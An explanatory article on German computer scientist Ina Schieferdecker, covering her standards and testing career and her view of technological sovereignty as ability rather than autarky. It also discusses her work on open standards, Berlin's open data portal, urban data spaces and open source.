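# Ina Schieferdecker on digital sovereignty, open source and public-interest technology

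## Who is Ina Schieferdecker, and in what roles has she spoken about sovereignty?

Ina Schieferdecker is a German computer scientist who spent about twenty-five years testing and standardising communication systems before moving into government. From October 2019 to June 2023 she led the department for technological sovereignty at Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF). She uses "technological sovereignty" to mean a political community's ability to shape for itself the development and use of technologies that affect its political and economic independence. She and Christoph March, an economist who worked at the same ministry, argue in *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky* (March and Schieferdecker, 2021) that this ability and international cooperation depend on each other.

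Her career affects how one should read that argument, because she wrote about sovereignty while running the government department responsible for it. Before and after that, she belonged to councils and associations that publish their own positions.

### Testing, standards and open systems

Schieferdecker joined Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin research institute for open communication systems, in October 1993, according to her *Curriculum vitæ of Ina K. Schieferdecker*. She headed its centre for testing, interoperability and performance from 1996 to 2005, then a centre for modelling and testing until 2013, and co-directed the institute from January 2015 to September 2019. From 2003 she was also a professor, with short breaks, at one or the other of two Berlin universities. She co-founded a company, Testing Technologies, and ran it for six years.

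Much of this work concerned testing whether products follow a common specification. Network switches from different makers, for example, have to understand each other's messages, so the makers build to the same specification, but engineers can interpret it differently. TTCN-3, the Testing and Test Control Notation, is a programming language for writing tests that check each product against the specification. The tester specifies which message to send to the device and which replies are correct. The test system sends the message, compares the reply with the expected one and records a verdict. The same test can run on every maker's product because it does not depend on how the product was built.

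Schieferdecker worked as an expert at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) from December 1998 to February 2014 on TTCN-3, a language that ETSI publishes as a standard. She was rapporteur, the person in charge of a draft, for the core language and for two sets of interfaces that connect a test to the equipment running it. An introduction to the language, which MaRDI portal's *Ina Schieferdecker* lists among her publications, appeared in the journal *Computer Networks* in 2003. She also helped write standards at the International Telecommunication Union and the Object Management Group, an industry consortium.

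TTCN-3 is an open standard, a published technical specification that any maker may implement so that products from different makers work together. This interoperability matters to sovereignty because it lets a customer replace one supplier and keep the rest of the system. With a closed system, the customer may have to keep the same supplier or replace everything.

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and pass on the code. A company can implement an open standard in secret code, and an open source program can store its files in a format that no other program reads, so a government that wants to be able to change suppliers has reason to ask about both. Open data is data that anyone may use and pass on, usually from public bodies, such as a city's timetables or air quality readings. Berlin Science Week's *Ina Schieferdecker* lists open data and urban data platforms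 among her research interests.

### Advisory councils, the ministry and afterwards

From 2016 Schieferdecker took on posts closer to politics. From October 2016 to September 2019 she worked with the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a scientific body that advises the federal government, on its flagship report about digital change and sustainability. In September 2017 she became one of the founding directors of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, subtitled "the German Internet Institute", which studies the networked society. In 2018 she joined a specialist group on regulation at the Federal Network Agency and, later that year, the High-Tech Forum, which advised the government on research policy.

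Nearly all of these appointments ended in September 2019, as did her professorship and her post at FOKUS. The following month she started at the BMBF as director-general for "Research for Technological Sovereignty and Innovation", so "technological sovereignty" was part of her job title before she published a definition of it. Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*, a speaker's biography from those years, lists the department's fields as quantum technologies, materials, microelectronics, communication, software and AI, and the future of work.

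While at the ministry, she also chaired the supervisory board of CISPA, a national research centre for information security, and sat on the supervisory boards of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. She sat on the supervisory board of SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, expressly as the representative of the federal administration.

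She left the ministry in June 2023 and now works as an independent researcher. She has also been an honorary professor at Technische Universität Berlin since February 2021. Some of her recent publications are in her old field. Her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ina Schieferdecker*, lists papers from 2025 on the use of AI in software testing.

She has since taken office in the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI), the largest professional association for computer science in the German-speaking world. It has about 20,000 personal members, according to VIER (2026), a company with an employee on the society's board. The society's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 27./28. Juni 2024 in Bensberg* (2024) lists Schieferdecker among the seven candidates that this board, the Präsidium, proposed for its 2024 election. In December 2024 she announced that she was joining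 it. The society's *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 29./30. Januar 2026 in Bensberg* (2026) records that the Präsidium elected her as one of two of its members to sit on the smaller executive board, the Vorstand, by 25 votes to none with two abstentions.

The society made digital sovereignty the theme of its annual conference in September 2024, as dblp's *54th INFORMATIK 2024* (2024) shows. The June 2024 meeting that put Schieferdecker on the candidate list also set up a working group on digital sovereignty, and the January 2026 meeting extended the group by a year. Harald Wehnes was appointed to head the group, and neither meeting's record of decisions names Schieferdecker as a member. Although she now helps to run the society, what it or the group publishes on sovereignty is therefore not evidence of her own opinion.

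### The words of the debate

Sovereignty in the older, political sense means that a state has the final say at home and is free from outside control. German speakers first applied the idea to software, data, networks and online services under the name "digital sovereignty", which is still the more common term. In July 2026 three senior German officials, Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026), described it in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* in terms of what the state, business and society can do with key digital technologies and critical infrastructure.

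A dossier by the researcher Esther Görnemann, which the science news service idw announced, divides digital sovereignty into hardware and infrastructure, code, and data. A city administration, for example, may keep its files on servers that a foreign company owns, edit them with programs whose code nobody in the city can inspect, and be unable to export them in a form that other programs read. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Görnemann also calls digital sovereignty a question of democratic self-determination rather than a purely technical term.

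Technological sovereignty extends the same idea to what policy documents call key technologies. March and Schieferdecker use the usual criteria from economists and the European Commission. A key technology has uses across the economy, requires much research and skill, and keeps improving quickly. It also makes innovations in other fields possible, and those innovations in turn advance it. Microelectronics meets all these criteria. Chips go into cars, telephones and hospital scanners, and better chips allow better scanners. The Commission's 2018 list has photonics, micro- and nanoelectronics, advanced materials and nanotechnology, the life sciences, advanced manufacturing, AI, and digital security and connectivity. March and Schieferdecker say they would "definitely" add data and quantum technologies. Much of the resulting list matches what Schieferdecker's department funded.

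Researchers who use the word sovereignty mostly don't mean autarky, in which a country makes everything at home and cuts back trade, although people who dislike the word often take it that way. Fraunhofer ISI, a sister institute of FOKUS that studies innovation, says sovereignty means keeping one's options open by building and maintaining one's own capabilities and avoiding one-sided dependence. A country's dependence is one-sided when it relies on a foreign supplier that does not rely on it in return and that it cannot easily replace. On this view, buying abroad is harmless if the buyer could go elsewhere or has something the seller needs. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise speak of the ability to make meaningful choices about technology and say they are not arguing for isolation.

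### Why Germany made sovereignty a policy aim

March and Schieferdecker call technological sovereignty a recurring issue and cite a 1983 work on it. They name several causes for its return, with different lessons to be drawn from them.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's worldwide surveillance. The concern for Europeans was that an ally could read their data. European governments and companies responded with proposals for technological sovereignty. Wikipedia's article *Technological sovereignty* lists among its references a Global Public Policy Institute analysis of the European proposals made after 5 June 2013, the day the first Snowden story appeared.

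Huawei of China was a leading supplier of equipment for the 5G mobile networks that European operators were planning, and the United States and China were in open confrontation over the company's role. March and Schieferdecker use the dispute to show how a new technology can create a new dependence. Once mobile networks become as vital as railways or the water supply, a country that lacks the underlying technology has to import parts of its essential infrastructure. They also mention "Made in China 2025", Beijing's strategy for leading the world in technology.

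Covid-19 brought shortages of face masks, vaccines and medicines because every country wanted them at once. Such shortages can occur without any government being hostile. These goods are not digital, which may help to explain why the broader term "technological sovereignty" came into wider use alongside the older term "digital sovereignty".

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed the danger of Germany's one-sided dependence on Russian natural gas. Schieferdecker and March had put their position in writing by June 2021, so the war cannot have prompted it, but the war did make their subject more urgent to others. In September 2025, the Council for Technological Sovereignty (Rat für technologische Souveränität), an expert body attached to her former ministry, gave geopolitical tension, global uncertainty and rivalry between political systems as reasons for this urgency.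 Its paper, *Technologische Souveränität strategisch sichern* (2025), describes sovereignty as the ability to guarantee access to key technologies at any time.

By then the aim had spread well beyond the research ministry. March and Schieferdecker had already found it in the European Commission's plans for data and AI, and in a strategy of the first Trump administration. Mollen, Piétron and Rohde wrote in *Von Souveränität zu Selbstbestimmung* (November 2026) that people of every political colour in Germany and Europe now take part in the debate, and that the debate has massive gaps. They focus on public-interest digital infrastructure, meaning networks, platforms, data and software provided or governed for the common good rather than mainly for profit. Because so many camps use the word "sovereignty", it is hard to tell what a speaker wants from the word alone, and a definition helps.

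### Whose views her texts state

Schieferdecker wrote her three main works on sovereignty with March. *Digitale Innovationen und Technologiesouveränität* (Schieferdecker and March, 2020) was a first attempt, published as six pages in a supplement to *Wirtschaftsdienst*, a German journal of economic policy. A longer English paper followed in June 2021 in a Technical University of Munich working paper series, and a journal version with the same title appeared in *International Studies Review* in April 2023. Schieferdecker was director-general at the BMBF on all three dates. The order of names changes between the German article and the English paper, but neither order shows who contributed which idea. The definition and the arguments for it belong to both Schieferdecker and March.

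On the title page of their 2021 paper, March and Schieferdecker state that their views "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of the BMBF or any other federal agency. Directly below, both list the ministry as their first address, and March gives a ministry e-mail address. Such disclaimers are routine for officials who publish research, and the Council for Technological Sovereignty also prints one. The disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for the text, but not whether the ministry agreed with it.

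The paper is thus good evidence of what Schieferdecker was willing to defend under her own name, but poor evidence of what the German government had decided. Even as evidence of her views, it calls for some caution, because German civil servants owe their employer restraint in public, and a serving department head who disagreed with the ministry would hardly have said so in a working paper. March and Schieferdecker put research, education and innovation policy "at the heart" of strengthening sovereignty, and hold that regulating technologies and shielding them from foreign access may matter but is not enough. This conclusion suits the ministry they worked for, the BMBF, whose job was to fund research and education. The conclusion could still be right, and they give reasons for it that anyone can check, but their agreement with the ministry's interests adds no weight to the case.

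The documents she did not sign can't be read as statements of her personal views. A WBGU report is the joint position of the council, and a BMBF strategy is the ministry's, whoever drafted it. Her membership or office shows that she took part or was responsible, but not that she would have chosen the same words or agreed with every point. She has been free of the ministry's constraints since June 2023, but all three main texts date from before then, the latest by only two months.

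## What does she mean by technological sovereignty, and why is it not self-sufficiency?

Schieferdecker's first published definition, in the 2020 article with March, starts from the citizen's right to control personal data. This right, which is constitutional in Germany, lets each person decide who may use and pass on data about them. Schieferdecker and March argue that companies put this right under pressure by claiming personal data as the basis of their business, and that the state has to protect its citizens. They also want the state to protect the market economy, which suffers when a few companies monopolise data.

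They therefore define sovereignty as a state's ability to guarantee its citizens' self-determination, and treat technological sovereignty as a foundation for it. In practice this means setting requirements for technologies, such as security, data protection, reliability, interoperability and sustainability, and enforcing them in the market. Suppose a German hospital buys patient monitors from abroad, and the law requires them to encrypt patients' data. Germany needs people who can write an effective requirement, check whether the imported monitors meet it, and connect them safely to the hospital's other systems. Schieferdecker had spent much of her career on this kind of checking. A country with these skills can keep importing, and with more confidence, so on this view sovereignty makes free trade easier.

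Schieferdecker and March say that Germany and Europe can follow neither China, where they see state totalitarianism, nor the United States, where they think companies have too much power to shape technology. One reason is the right to control one's data, and the other is that Europeans redistribute more income and want growth to benefit everyone. They cite research that links weaker redistribution to riskier, more disruptive innovation, and illustrate the link by plotting inequality against venture capital in about a dozen countries. That is too few countries to establish that one causes the other, but the chart explains why they don't want Europe to enter a "disruption race" on American or Chinese terms.

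They instead want a policy that builds on Germany's and Europe's strengths and values. They also ask the state to strengthen European competitors in data infrastructure, where the advantages of size keep a full European alternative from emerging. The state would then be helping some competitors as well as setting the rules for all of them.

### The definitions of 2021

In the longer 2021 paper, March and Schieferdecker start with sovereignty in general, rather than with data protection as before, and work towards technology in four steps.

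March and Schieferdecker first define sovereignty in its older, political sense. They take this definition from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, with the condition that the authority with the final say must be legitimate and effective. Some scholars treat sovereignty as a legal status that a state either has or lacks, but March and Schieferdecker treat it as a matter of degree, because a state needs certain capacities to enforce its laws. They also hold that sovereignty belongs to the people, so the skills of citizens and companies count toward it along with the government's.

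In their second step, they turn this into an ability. Political sovereignty becomes a community's ability to "self-determinedly resolve collective action problems", such as passing laws or managing a shared fishery, where people have to act together to get what they want. Economic sovereignty is the state's ability to further its people's economic interests. Technological sovereignty is then the ability to shape the technologies that affect the other two. It covers identifying, understanding, assessing, developing, advancing, producing, using and incorporating key technologies. But they say that being able to produce something must not be confused with trying to produce every key technology or component at home.

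March and Schieferdecker count eight ways in which technology affects sovereignty:

1. Growth depends on technical progress, above all in rich countries whose populations barely grow or shrink.
2. New technologies need new laws, and some become public infrastructure. Data policy was as new in the 1970s as the regulation of AI was in 2021.
3. Technology speeds up globalisation, so that decisions in one country, such as American rules on data, have effects in others.
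4. Power moves to companies, which know more about their products than governments do and can set the first rules. Digital companies can also avoid taxes that depend on having premises in a country.
5. Many digital markets end up with one winner, because a service gets more useful as more people join it and cheaper to run as it grows. Citizens then have less choice.
6. Dependence on other countries changes, in either direction. Batteries need rare earths, more than 90% of which came from China at the time, but renewable energy reduces the need for foreign oil and gas.
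7. New threats to security appear. Cyberattacks are the obvious case, and the list also includes climate change, as a result of earlier technology.
8. New media change how citizens inform themselves and which group they feel they belong to.

These effects are good evidence that technology matters to a state's freedom of action, but it doesn't follow that a country must be able to develop that technology. Closing a tax loophole, for example, takes good tax lawyers more than good software engineers. March and Schieferdecker answer that governments also need competitive companies at home, because those companies spread domestic standards and rules.

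### Why regulating afterwards is not enough

March and Schieferdecker want ability as well as law mainly because they accept a premise from the ethics of technology, that designs embed norms and values. The designers of a messaging service, for instance, decide whether messages sit in readable form on a central computer. If they do, a later law can forbid the operator to read them, but making that impossible requires a different design. March and Schieferdecker conclude that a country has to defend its sovereignty along the whole chain from basic research to everyday use.

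They take this premise from other authors and don't argue for it. Someone could accept it and still want less than they do. For example, governments have long required seat belts in cars, including imported ones, without making the cars. The paper contains three replies to this objection. Lawmakers need detailed knowledge of a technology to regulate it without stifling it. Regulators need to be able to test whether a product has the properties the law requires. And some threats, especially to security, can only be met by using and improving the technology. The first two replies justify expertise in regulation and testing, which a country could have without an industry of its own. Only the third clearly calls for research and development.

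March and Schieferdecker draw on James Buchanan, an American economist who described two roles for the state. The protective state makes and enforces the law, and they see in this role possible support for Europe's antitrust cases against large technology companies. The productive state supplies goods that people could not produce alone or through the market. Research is the standard example. Everyone can use a published result, so a company that pays for research can't keep all the benefit and will tend to fund too little.

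Beyond basic research, they want the state to help turn results into products, buy innovative technology, promote standards and pay for education. They add that the state may have to support a country's own version of a technology that the market already supplies, or even create a market. A newcomer with a good product can fail simply because customers stay with the product everybody else uses, and public money may help it overcome that.

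This part of their argument comes closest to self-sufficiency. Paying to make something that others already sell goes well beyond being able to make it, and they give no rule for deciding when it is worth the money.

### The trade argument, in both directions

The classic case against self-sufficiency goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Two countries both gain if each makes what it is relatively best at and buys the rest from the other. A country that makes everything itself misses out on this gain. March and Schieferdecker don't dispute that. They say Ricardo's model explains little about where a country's strengths come from or how they change, and they use later theories to argue that technological ability and trade reinforce each other.

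The first way ability helps trade is by creating something to sell. New products tend to start in rich countries, which have more researchers, more demanding customers and high wages that push companies to innovate. Other countries then learn to make them more cheaply, and the first country has to come up with new ones. The studies they cite find that research and development raises the volume and quality of exports, and the share that is technology-intensive.

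It also reduces the seller's advantage in knowledge. A buyer who can't tell a sound component from a faulty one will pay only an average price, and makers of sound components may not want to sell at that price. If the buyer's country can test and certify imports, sound components can sell for more. The same economic reasoning applies to the hospital example.

A country also needs its own knowledge to learn from imported technology, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. A company that does its own research is better at spotting useful work elsewhere, adapting it and building foreign parts into a complex system. One study that March and Schieferdecker cite found that Chinese companies with more research staff or facilities gained more from foreign technology.

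Trade, in turn, gives a company more customers to spread the cost of research over and more competitors to keep ahead of. It lets countries divide research between them and use each other's results. Some research facilities cost more than any one country can afford. Trade also widens choice. Germany and France both make cars but also sell them to each other, so buyers in both countries have more models to choose from. Since March and Schieferdecker trace a community's sovereignty back to its members' freedom to choose, they count this variety as a gain in sovereignty too.

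The evidence that ability leads to trade is stronger than the evidence that trade builds ability. They report that early studies found much stronger support for the first claim and only weak support for the second. They cite six more recent studies in favour of the second, but concede in a footnote that many of these focus on companies' productivity, from which they think a link to technological sovereignty follows "straightforwardly". It does not always follow. A bakery that buys a better foreign oven, for example, bakes more bread per hour without learning how to make ovens.

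This weakness matters because the claim that autarky damages sovereignty depends on the second direction, in which trade increases ability. If trade did little for ability, a closed country would be poorer but not necessarily less capable. March and Schieferdecker nevertheless put the claim more bluntly in 2023 than in 2021. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version in *International Studies Review* calls autarky "detrimental rather than helpful" to technological sovereignty. The shared cost of research and access to foreign knowledge are still good reasons to believe the claim, but the productivity studies support it less than one would expect from how many there are.

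### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Their best example of ability through cooperation is the machine that prints the most advanced microchips. It projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can produce structures smaller than 10 nanometres, about a ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Using it requires extremely precise mirrors and a very powerful light source.

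The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. When March and Schieferdecker wrote, it had more than 60% of the world market for all lithography machines. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the key parts for the optics and the light source. ASML's customers include Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the largest chip manufacturers.

Public support began long before there was a product. In 1985 European governments launched EUREKA, a programme for joint research by companies, universities and institutes in different countries. Thirteen countries started JESSI, a EUREKA microchip initiative that ran from 1989 to 1996. Successor programmes followed, and from 2001 to 2005 three of their projects dealt specifically with EUV. ASML, Zeiss or both were partners in each project. The European Union added its own funding from 2008. Germany spent nearly €100 million on EUV from 1998 to 2021,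 a little over €4 million a year.

The case shows that a technology can take thirty years to reach the market and that no country had to develop it alone. It is weaker evidence that public money was decisive, because ASML's customers also invested and March and Schieferdecker don't estimate what the companies would have done without subsidies. They do cite two studies that found that EUREKA had a positive effect on participating companies in general.

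JESSI, one of the same programmes, was meant to win back ground that Europe had lost to Asia and the United States in microchips, but by 2020 Europe still had only about 10% of the world's chip manufacturing. Although Europe can build the machine that prints the most advanced chips, it still has to buy most of its chips from elsewhere, and March and Schieferdecker themselves describe its dependence on Asian and American suppliers as strong.

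### When a supplier stops selling

A country can know how to make something and still go without it when a seller cuts off supply. March and Schieferdecker give the 2020 shortage of face masks as one reason for the debate. Many countries knew how to make masks then, but they lacked the masks themselves and the factories to make enough of them quickly.

*Technology sovereignty*, a Fraunhofer ISI position paper by Edler, Blind and colleagues (2020), includes supply in its definition. A state is sovereign if it can provide the technologies it considers critical, either by developing them or by getting them from elsewhere without one-sided dependence. Edler and colleagues would ask whether a technology is indispensable, whether a shock could interrupt access to it, what exactly it is needed for, and whether a substitute exists. They would then assess both Europe's own abilities and the security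 of supply from outside, looking at the EU as a whole because national borders matter less inside the single market. Masks would fail this test in a pandemic because their supply would not be secure, even if Europeans understood the technology well.

March and Schieferdecker say that their definition coincides with the institute's, but they criticize the institute for not connecting its definition to political sovereignty and for leaving open who in a state should develop and apply the technology. For masks, however, a government following one definition would fund research and training, while a government following the other would build up stocks or sign contracts with several suppliers.

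The paper allows the reply that a country can start producing something sooner if it already knows how. A country can also bargain if it makes something the other side needs. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites work by Farrell and Newman on how actors at the centre of global networks can use their position as leverage. ASML, which makes lithography machines, gives Europe such a position. The review also describes how strength in one layer of technology can coexist with weakness in another, as in Europe's chip industry. Leverage from lithography machines might deter a foreign government from stopping chip exports. If it didn't, Europe would need factories, which take years to build.

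Later definitions tend to include supply. Baldoni and Di Luna (2025), in *Sovereignty in the digital era*, define digital sovereignty mainly as continuous access to dependable technology, which political and economic action, among other things, can interrupt. *Strategically securing technological sovereignty* (DLR Projektträger, 2025), the English version of a paper by the council that advises Schieferdecker's former ministry, includes control of key technologies from research to manufacturing and deployment. FIW (2023), an Austrian centre for research on international economics, cites March and Schieferdecker and combines the two approaches. It wants Europe to master critical technologies, to have several suppliers in friendly countries, or both.

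Schieferdecker and March started from the citizen in 2020, but citizens have had less attention since. In a 2023 article, *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy*, Edler and others define sovereignty as a government's ability to act within the international system, and as a means to competitiveness and to large social and economic changes. *Who Can Change Course?* reports a 2024 finding by Mügge that EU debate about AI sovereignty generally gives more weight to competitiveness and legal independence than to the sovereignty of citizens. March and Schieferdecker's own paper also moved somewhat away from citizens. It keeps the principle that sovereignty belongs to the people, but most of its evidence concerns exports, companies and research.

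### The free-trade objection

In *Europas Streben nach Technologiesouveränität* (2020), written for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Bauer and Erixon object to what governments are likely to do in the name of sovereignty. They accept that few European politicians want complete isolation. But they fear protectionism, which they associate especially with France, in the form of subsidies for companies picked by politicians and rules that keep foreign services out. In their view, German exporters would then pay more for worse technology, and small companies would suffer most. They propose "technological openness" instead, with a deeper European single market and closer cooperation on rules with the United States and other partners.

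They use the pandemic as evidence. Foreign cloud, payment and communication services kept working during the lockdowns, while a few national and European ones did not prove themselves, so they argue that foreign technology made Europeans more sovereign. This is a fair point against replacing good services for the sake of it. But the digital services they discuss stayed available, so their experience is little evidence of what would happen if a foreign government ordered such a service to stop. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, helped pay for the study. The argument doesn't depend on who paid for it, but the association's members had an interest in the conclusion.

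March and Schieferdecker agree with much of this. They too reject isolation and want more trade. In the 2023 abstract, they warn that vested interests benefit when people mistake sovereignty for autarky. Their main disagreement with Bauer and Erixon is over subsidies. Bauer and Erixon think it wasteful to copy first-class technology that is already for sale, and point to public money lost on coal mining and parts of the solar industry. March and Schieferdecker would sometimes pay for a home-grown version, because a better or more trustworthy rival may never get a chance in a market with one dominant supplier.

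Both can be right about different technologies, so a government needs a way to tell the cases apart. Edler and colleagues' questions about substitutes and security of supply would help, and March and Schieferdecker could adopt them without changing their definition. Measuring sovereignty is harder, since March and Schieferdecker treat it as a matter of degree but offer no scale for it, and *The Geoeconomics of Venture Capital* (2026) still describes systematic comparisons between countries as limited. Without a scale, neither a ministry nor its critics can easily show whether a subsidy has made the country more sovereign.

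## What role does she give to open source, open data and public digital infrastructure?

A government can become less dependent on a supplier by funding a domestic competitor, or by insisting on technology that it can inspect, connect to other systems and replace. Schieferdecker worked on this kind of openness for two decades before she joined the ministry, first on open standards and later on open data as well. She has published much less about open source, and she wrote her texts on public digital infrastructure with others.

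### Open standards

The strongest evidence of her own view is on open standards, where she spent about fifteen years as an ETSI expert on the test language TTCN-3. She evidently thought common specifications were worth the effort, but she could have thought so without having any opinion on Europe's dependence on others.

In their 2020 article, she and March made the political argument that the size of Europe's market allows it to set standards for the world. One of their examples is GSM, the standard for digital mobile phones that European countries agreed on in the 1980s. Companies that wanted to sell equipment for GSM networks had to follow the standard, and operators on other continents later adopted it. Their other example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. These companies may find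 it simpler to follow the European rules everywhere than to run two versions of a service.

The two examples support different policies. GSM fits the argument that sovereignty depends on ability, because Europeans had to design a working phone network before anyone else could adopt it. The EU could pass a data protection law without having a large search engine or social network of its own, which suggests that a big market can sometimes make up for missing ability. Setting a standard also doesn't secure an industry for good. European phone makers did very well in the GSM years, then lost the smartphone market to Apple and makers of phones running Google's Android.

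In their 2021 paper, March and Schieferdecker focus more on the role of companies. Many standards arise when one company's product wins in the market. When a committee sets the standard, companies take part to get their own patents into it. An open standard can therefore be free to read but still cost money to use, because every manufacturer needs a licence for those patents. March and Schieferdecker expect more standards to come from a mixture of markets, committees and government rules, so a country that wants influence needs competent people in all three.

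### Open data in Berlin

In 2011 Schieferdecker headed the project that built a public data portal for Berlin, according to data.europa.eu's *An Open Data Portal for Berlin* (2011). Wolfgang Both of the city's economics department directed the work. The portal opened that September and was the first of any German city. *Berlin Open Data Strategy* (Barnickel, Flügge and colleagues, 2012), a study commissioned by the city, followed four months later and set out a plan for the portal's future. Schieferdecker edited it with Both and is one of its eight authors, so its recommendations are the group's.

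FOKUS had found that Berlin already published a lot of information, but mostly as PDF documents with figures that officials had summed up and interpreted. Programs could do little with these documents, and restrictive licences made it hard to build a business on the data.

Barnickel and colleagues wanted to reverse the usual rule and make everything public unless it was specifically marked secret. The city would hold back personal and security-critical data and publish the rest in machine-readable formats that follow recognised standards. The normal licence would be CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the material, even commercially, if they name the source. Offices would have to explain exceptions, and fees would be rare. Berlin would therefore give up some potential income, as it had also looked to data sales to help repair its budget.

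One of the first apps on the portal showed the current ozone level in the city. The data for such an app would come from an office that records the readings and keeps them on its own system, since under the strategy, data stays with whoever maintains it. The office writes a short description of the data, called metadata, which includes its format, its licence and a person to contact. A catalogue program named CKAN stores the description and links to the data, while a second program, Drupal, produces the web pages that visitors see. A developer finds the entry, checks that the licence allows an app, and writes a program that fetches the readings. Other catalogues can copy the entry, so people can also find it through a national or European portal.

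Copying between catalogues works only if they all describe data in the same way. FOKUS drew up a metadata scheme based on the experience of existing portals in Britain, London and Vienna and on a survey of European cities. Barcelona, Amsterdam and Paris were also to use it. Barnickel and colleagues warn that without joint standards each city would build an isolated solution. Schieferdecker continued to work on this problem in a paper on measuring metadata quality, written with Konrad Johannes Reiche and Edzard Höfig and published in the conference proceedings *CeDEM14* (Parycek and Edelmann, 2014).

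FOKUS also carried out a national study of more than 570 pages for the federal interior ministry, *Open Government Data Deutschland* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2012). The government announced that it would follow the main recommendation and set up a pilot portal by 2013, according to the blog post *German government publishes study on Open Government Data* (2012).

Barnickel and colleagues argue for open data on the grounds of transparency, citizen participation and new business. They cite a 2010 survey in which 88% of respondents were strongly in favour of authorities publishing non-personal information. Open data can also help sovereignty, because a city that keeps its data in standard formats can change its software without losing the data. But a CC BY licence gives a large foreign company the same rights as a start-up in Berlin, and the large company may have more people to exploit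 the data. Berlin later made openness the default by regulation, but its offices have been slow to apply the rule.

### Who controls a city's data

Control became a central question in *Urbane Datenräume* (Schieferdecker, Bruns and colleagues, 2018), a study of urban data by three Fraunhofer institutes. The BMBF, which Schieferdecker joined in 2019, commissioned the study. The researchers examined what data Bonn, Cologne, Dortmund and Emden held. They summarised their advice for municipalities in a handout, *Handreichung zur Studie »Urbane Datenräume«* (Schieferdecker, Bruns and colleagues, 2019).

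Schieferdecker and colleagues complain that companies from elsewhere earn money from data on residents' behavior that they collect on municipal infrastructure such as streets. City budgets and small local companies gain little from this. Cities often don't know what data they have because departments store it separately in proprietary systems. In the handout, they propose an "urban data space" to restore the municipality's sovereignty over data and give it more room to act.

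An urban data space gives users a common point of access to data that stays distributed, for example with the bodies that provide it. It includes all data relevant to the city, whether free, for sale or internal to an office or company, so not all of it is open.

Suppose Cologne wants to divert traffic on days with high ozone. It needs ozone readings, which are open, and bus positions, which the municipal transport company may keep internal. It may also have to buy traffic speed data from a navigation company. With a common platform, the traffic office could combine all three through standard interfaces, while each holder kept its own data and set terms for its use. If any of the data concerned identifiable people, data protection law would limit what the office could do with it.

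The interfaces matter most in *Data Governance and Sovereignty in Urban Data Spaces* (Cuno, Bruns and colleagues, 2019), an academic paper from the same project. Schieferdecker is the last of its five authors. Cuno and colleagues consider open, standardised interfaces essential for avoiding vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving is too costly or difficult. As with network equipment, a published interface would let the transport company replace its system without disturbing the traffic office's program.

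Their design draws on existing specifications, including DIN SPEC 91357, "Open Urban Platform" (OUP), from the German standards institute DIN. The approach also appears in practical guidance, where *Nutzen urbaner Datenplattformen*, by the coordination office for Germany's model smart city projects (Koordinierungs- und Transferstelle Modellprojekte Smart Cities), bases its diagram of such a platform on the "OUP Core Services".

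The legal questions are less settled than the technical ones. Cuno and colleagues write that automatically collected data on citizens' behaviour remains the citizens' property, but they also describe gaps in the law on data ownership and a call for a new right to close them, so their first statement reads more as a goal than as a description of the law. Schieferdecker and colleagues say in the handout that rules on who may exploit data are missing, which leaves the question of municipal data sovereignty open. A good interface makes it easy for a navigation company to share its traffic data, but the city still needs a contract or a law to require it to do so.

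### Public digital infrastructure

A city data platform is a small example of public-interest digital infrastructure. In 2021 March and Schieferdecker applied the idea on a larger scale. They expect systems for high-performance computing and for supplying and exchanging data to become essential infrastructure that the state provides. They add that governments may need new ways to share the cost, because internet infrastructure can benefit people far beyond the taxpayers who finance it.

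March and Schieferdecker make this strong claim only in passing. They don't say whether the state should own a computing centre, hire a company to run it or only guarantee access, though these choices affect sovereignty differently. A ministry that owns its computing centre but runs one foreign company's closed software on it still depends on that company.

The WBGU, the advisory council on global change, discussed the subject at greater length in its 2019 report *Unsere gemeinsame digitale Zukunft* ("Our Common Digital Future"), to which Schieferdecker contributed. The council wants public digital services to be open to everyone. It also wants to protect and extend digital commons, meaning knowledge, data and software that people can share and use together. Wikipedia is one example. The council focuses mainly on sustainability and the common good, whereas March and Schieferdecker write mostly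 about innovation and trade.

### Open source and its limits

Schieferdecker's published case for open source is brief. A 2023 book chapter of hers names open source, alongside licensing, as a preferred way for software research to reach users. In microelectronics, research reaches users through patents and expensive plants. The difference makes sense, since others can copy a program put online by a research group at almost no cost, while a new chip design is of little use without a factory. But this argument is about getting research into use, and it doesn't follow that a government should prefer open source when it buys software.

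In the handout for municipalities, Schieferdecker and colleagues propose building urban data spaces with open software, open interfaces and open formats. They list cities' lack of knowledge about available software as one of the obstacles. The Berlin portal had already relied on the open source programs CKAN and Drupal.

Others have made a fuller case for open source in government. In a December 2024 statement, Adriana Groh of the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German body that funds open source software, argues that public bodies need to be able to change providers and to help develop software or adapt it to their needs (Groh, 2024). Groh points to Thuringia's procurement law, which gives open source priority if it meets the technical and economic requirements.

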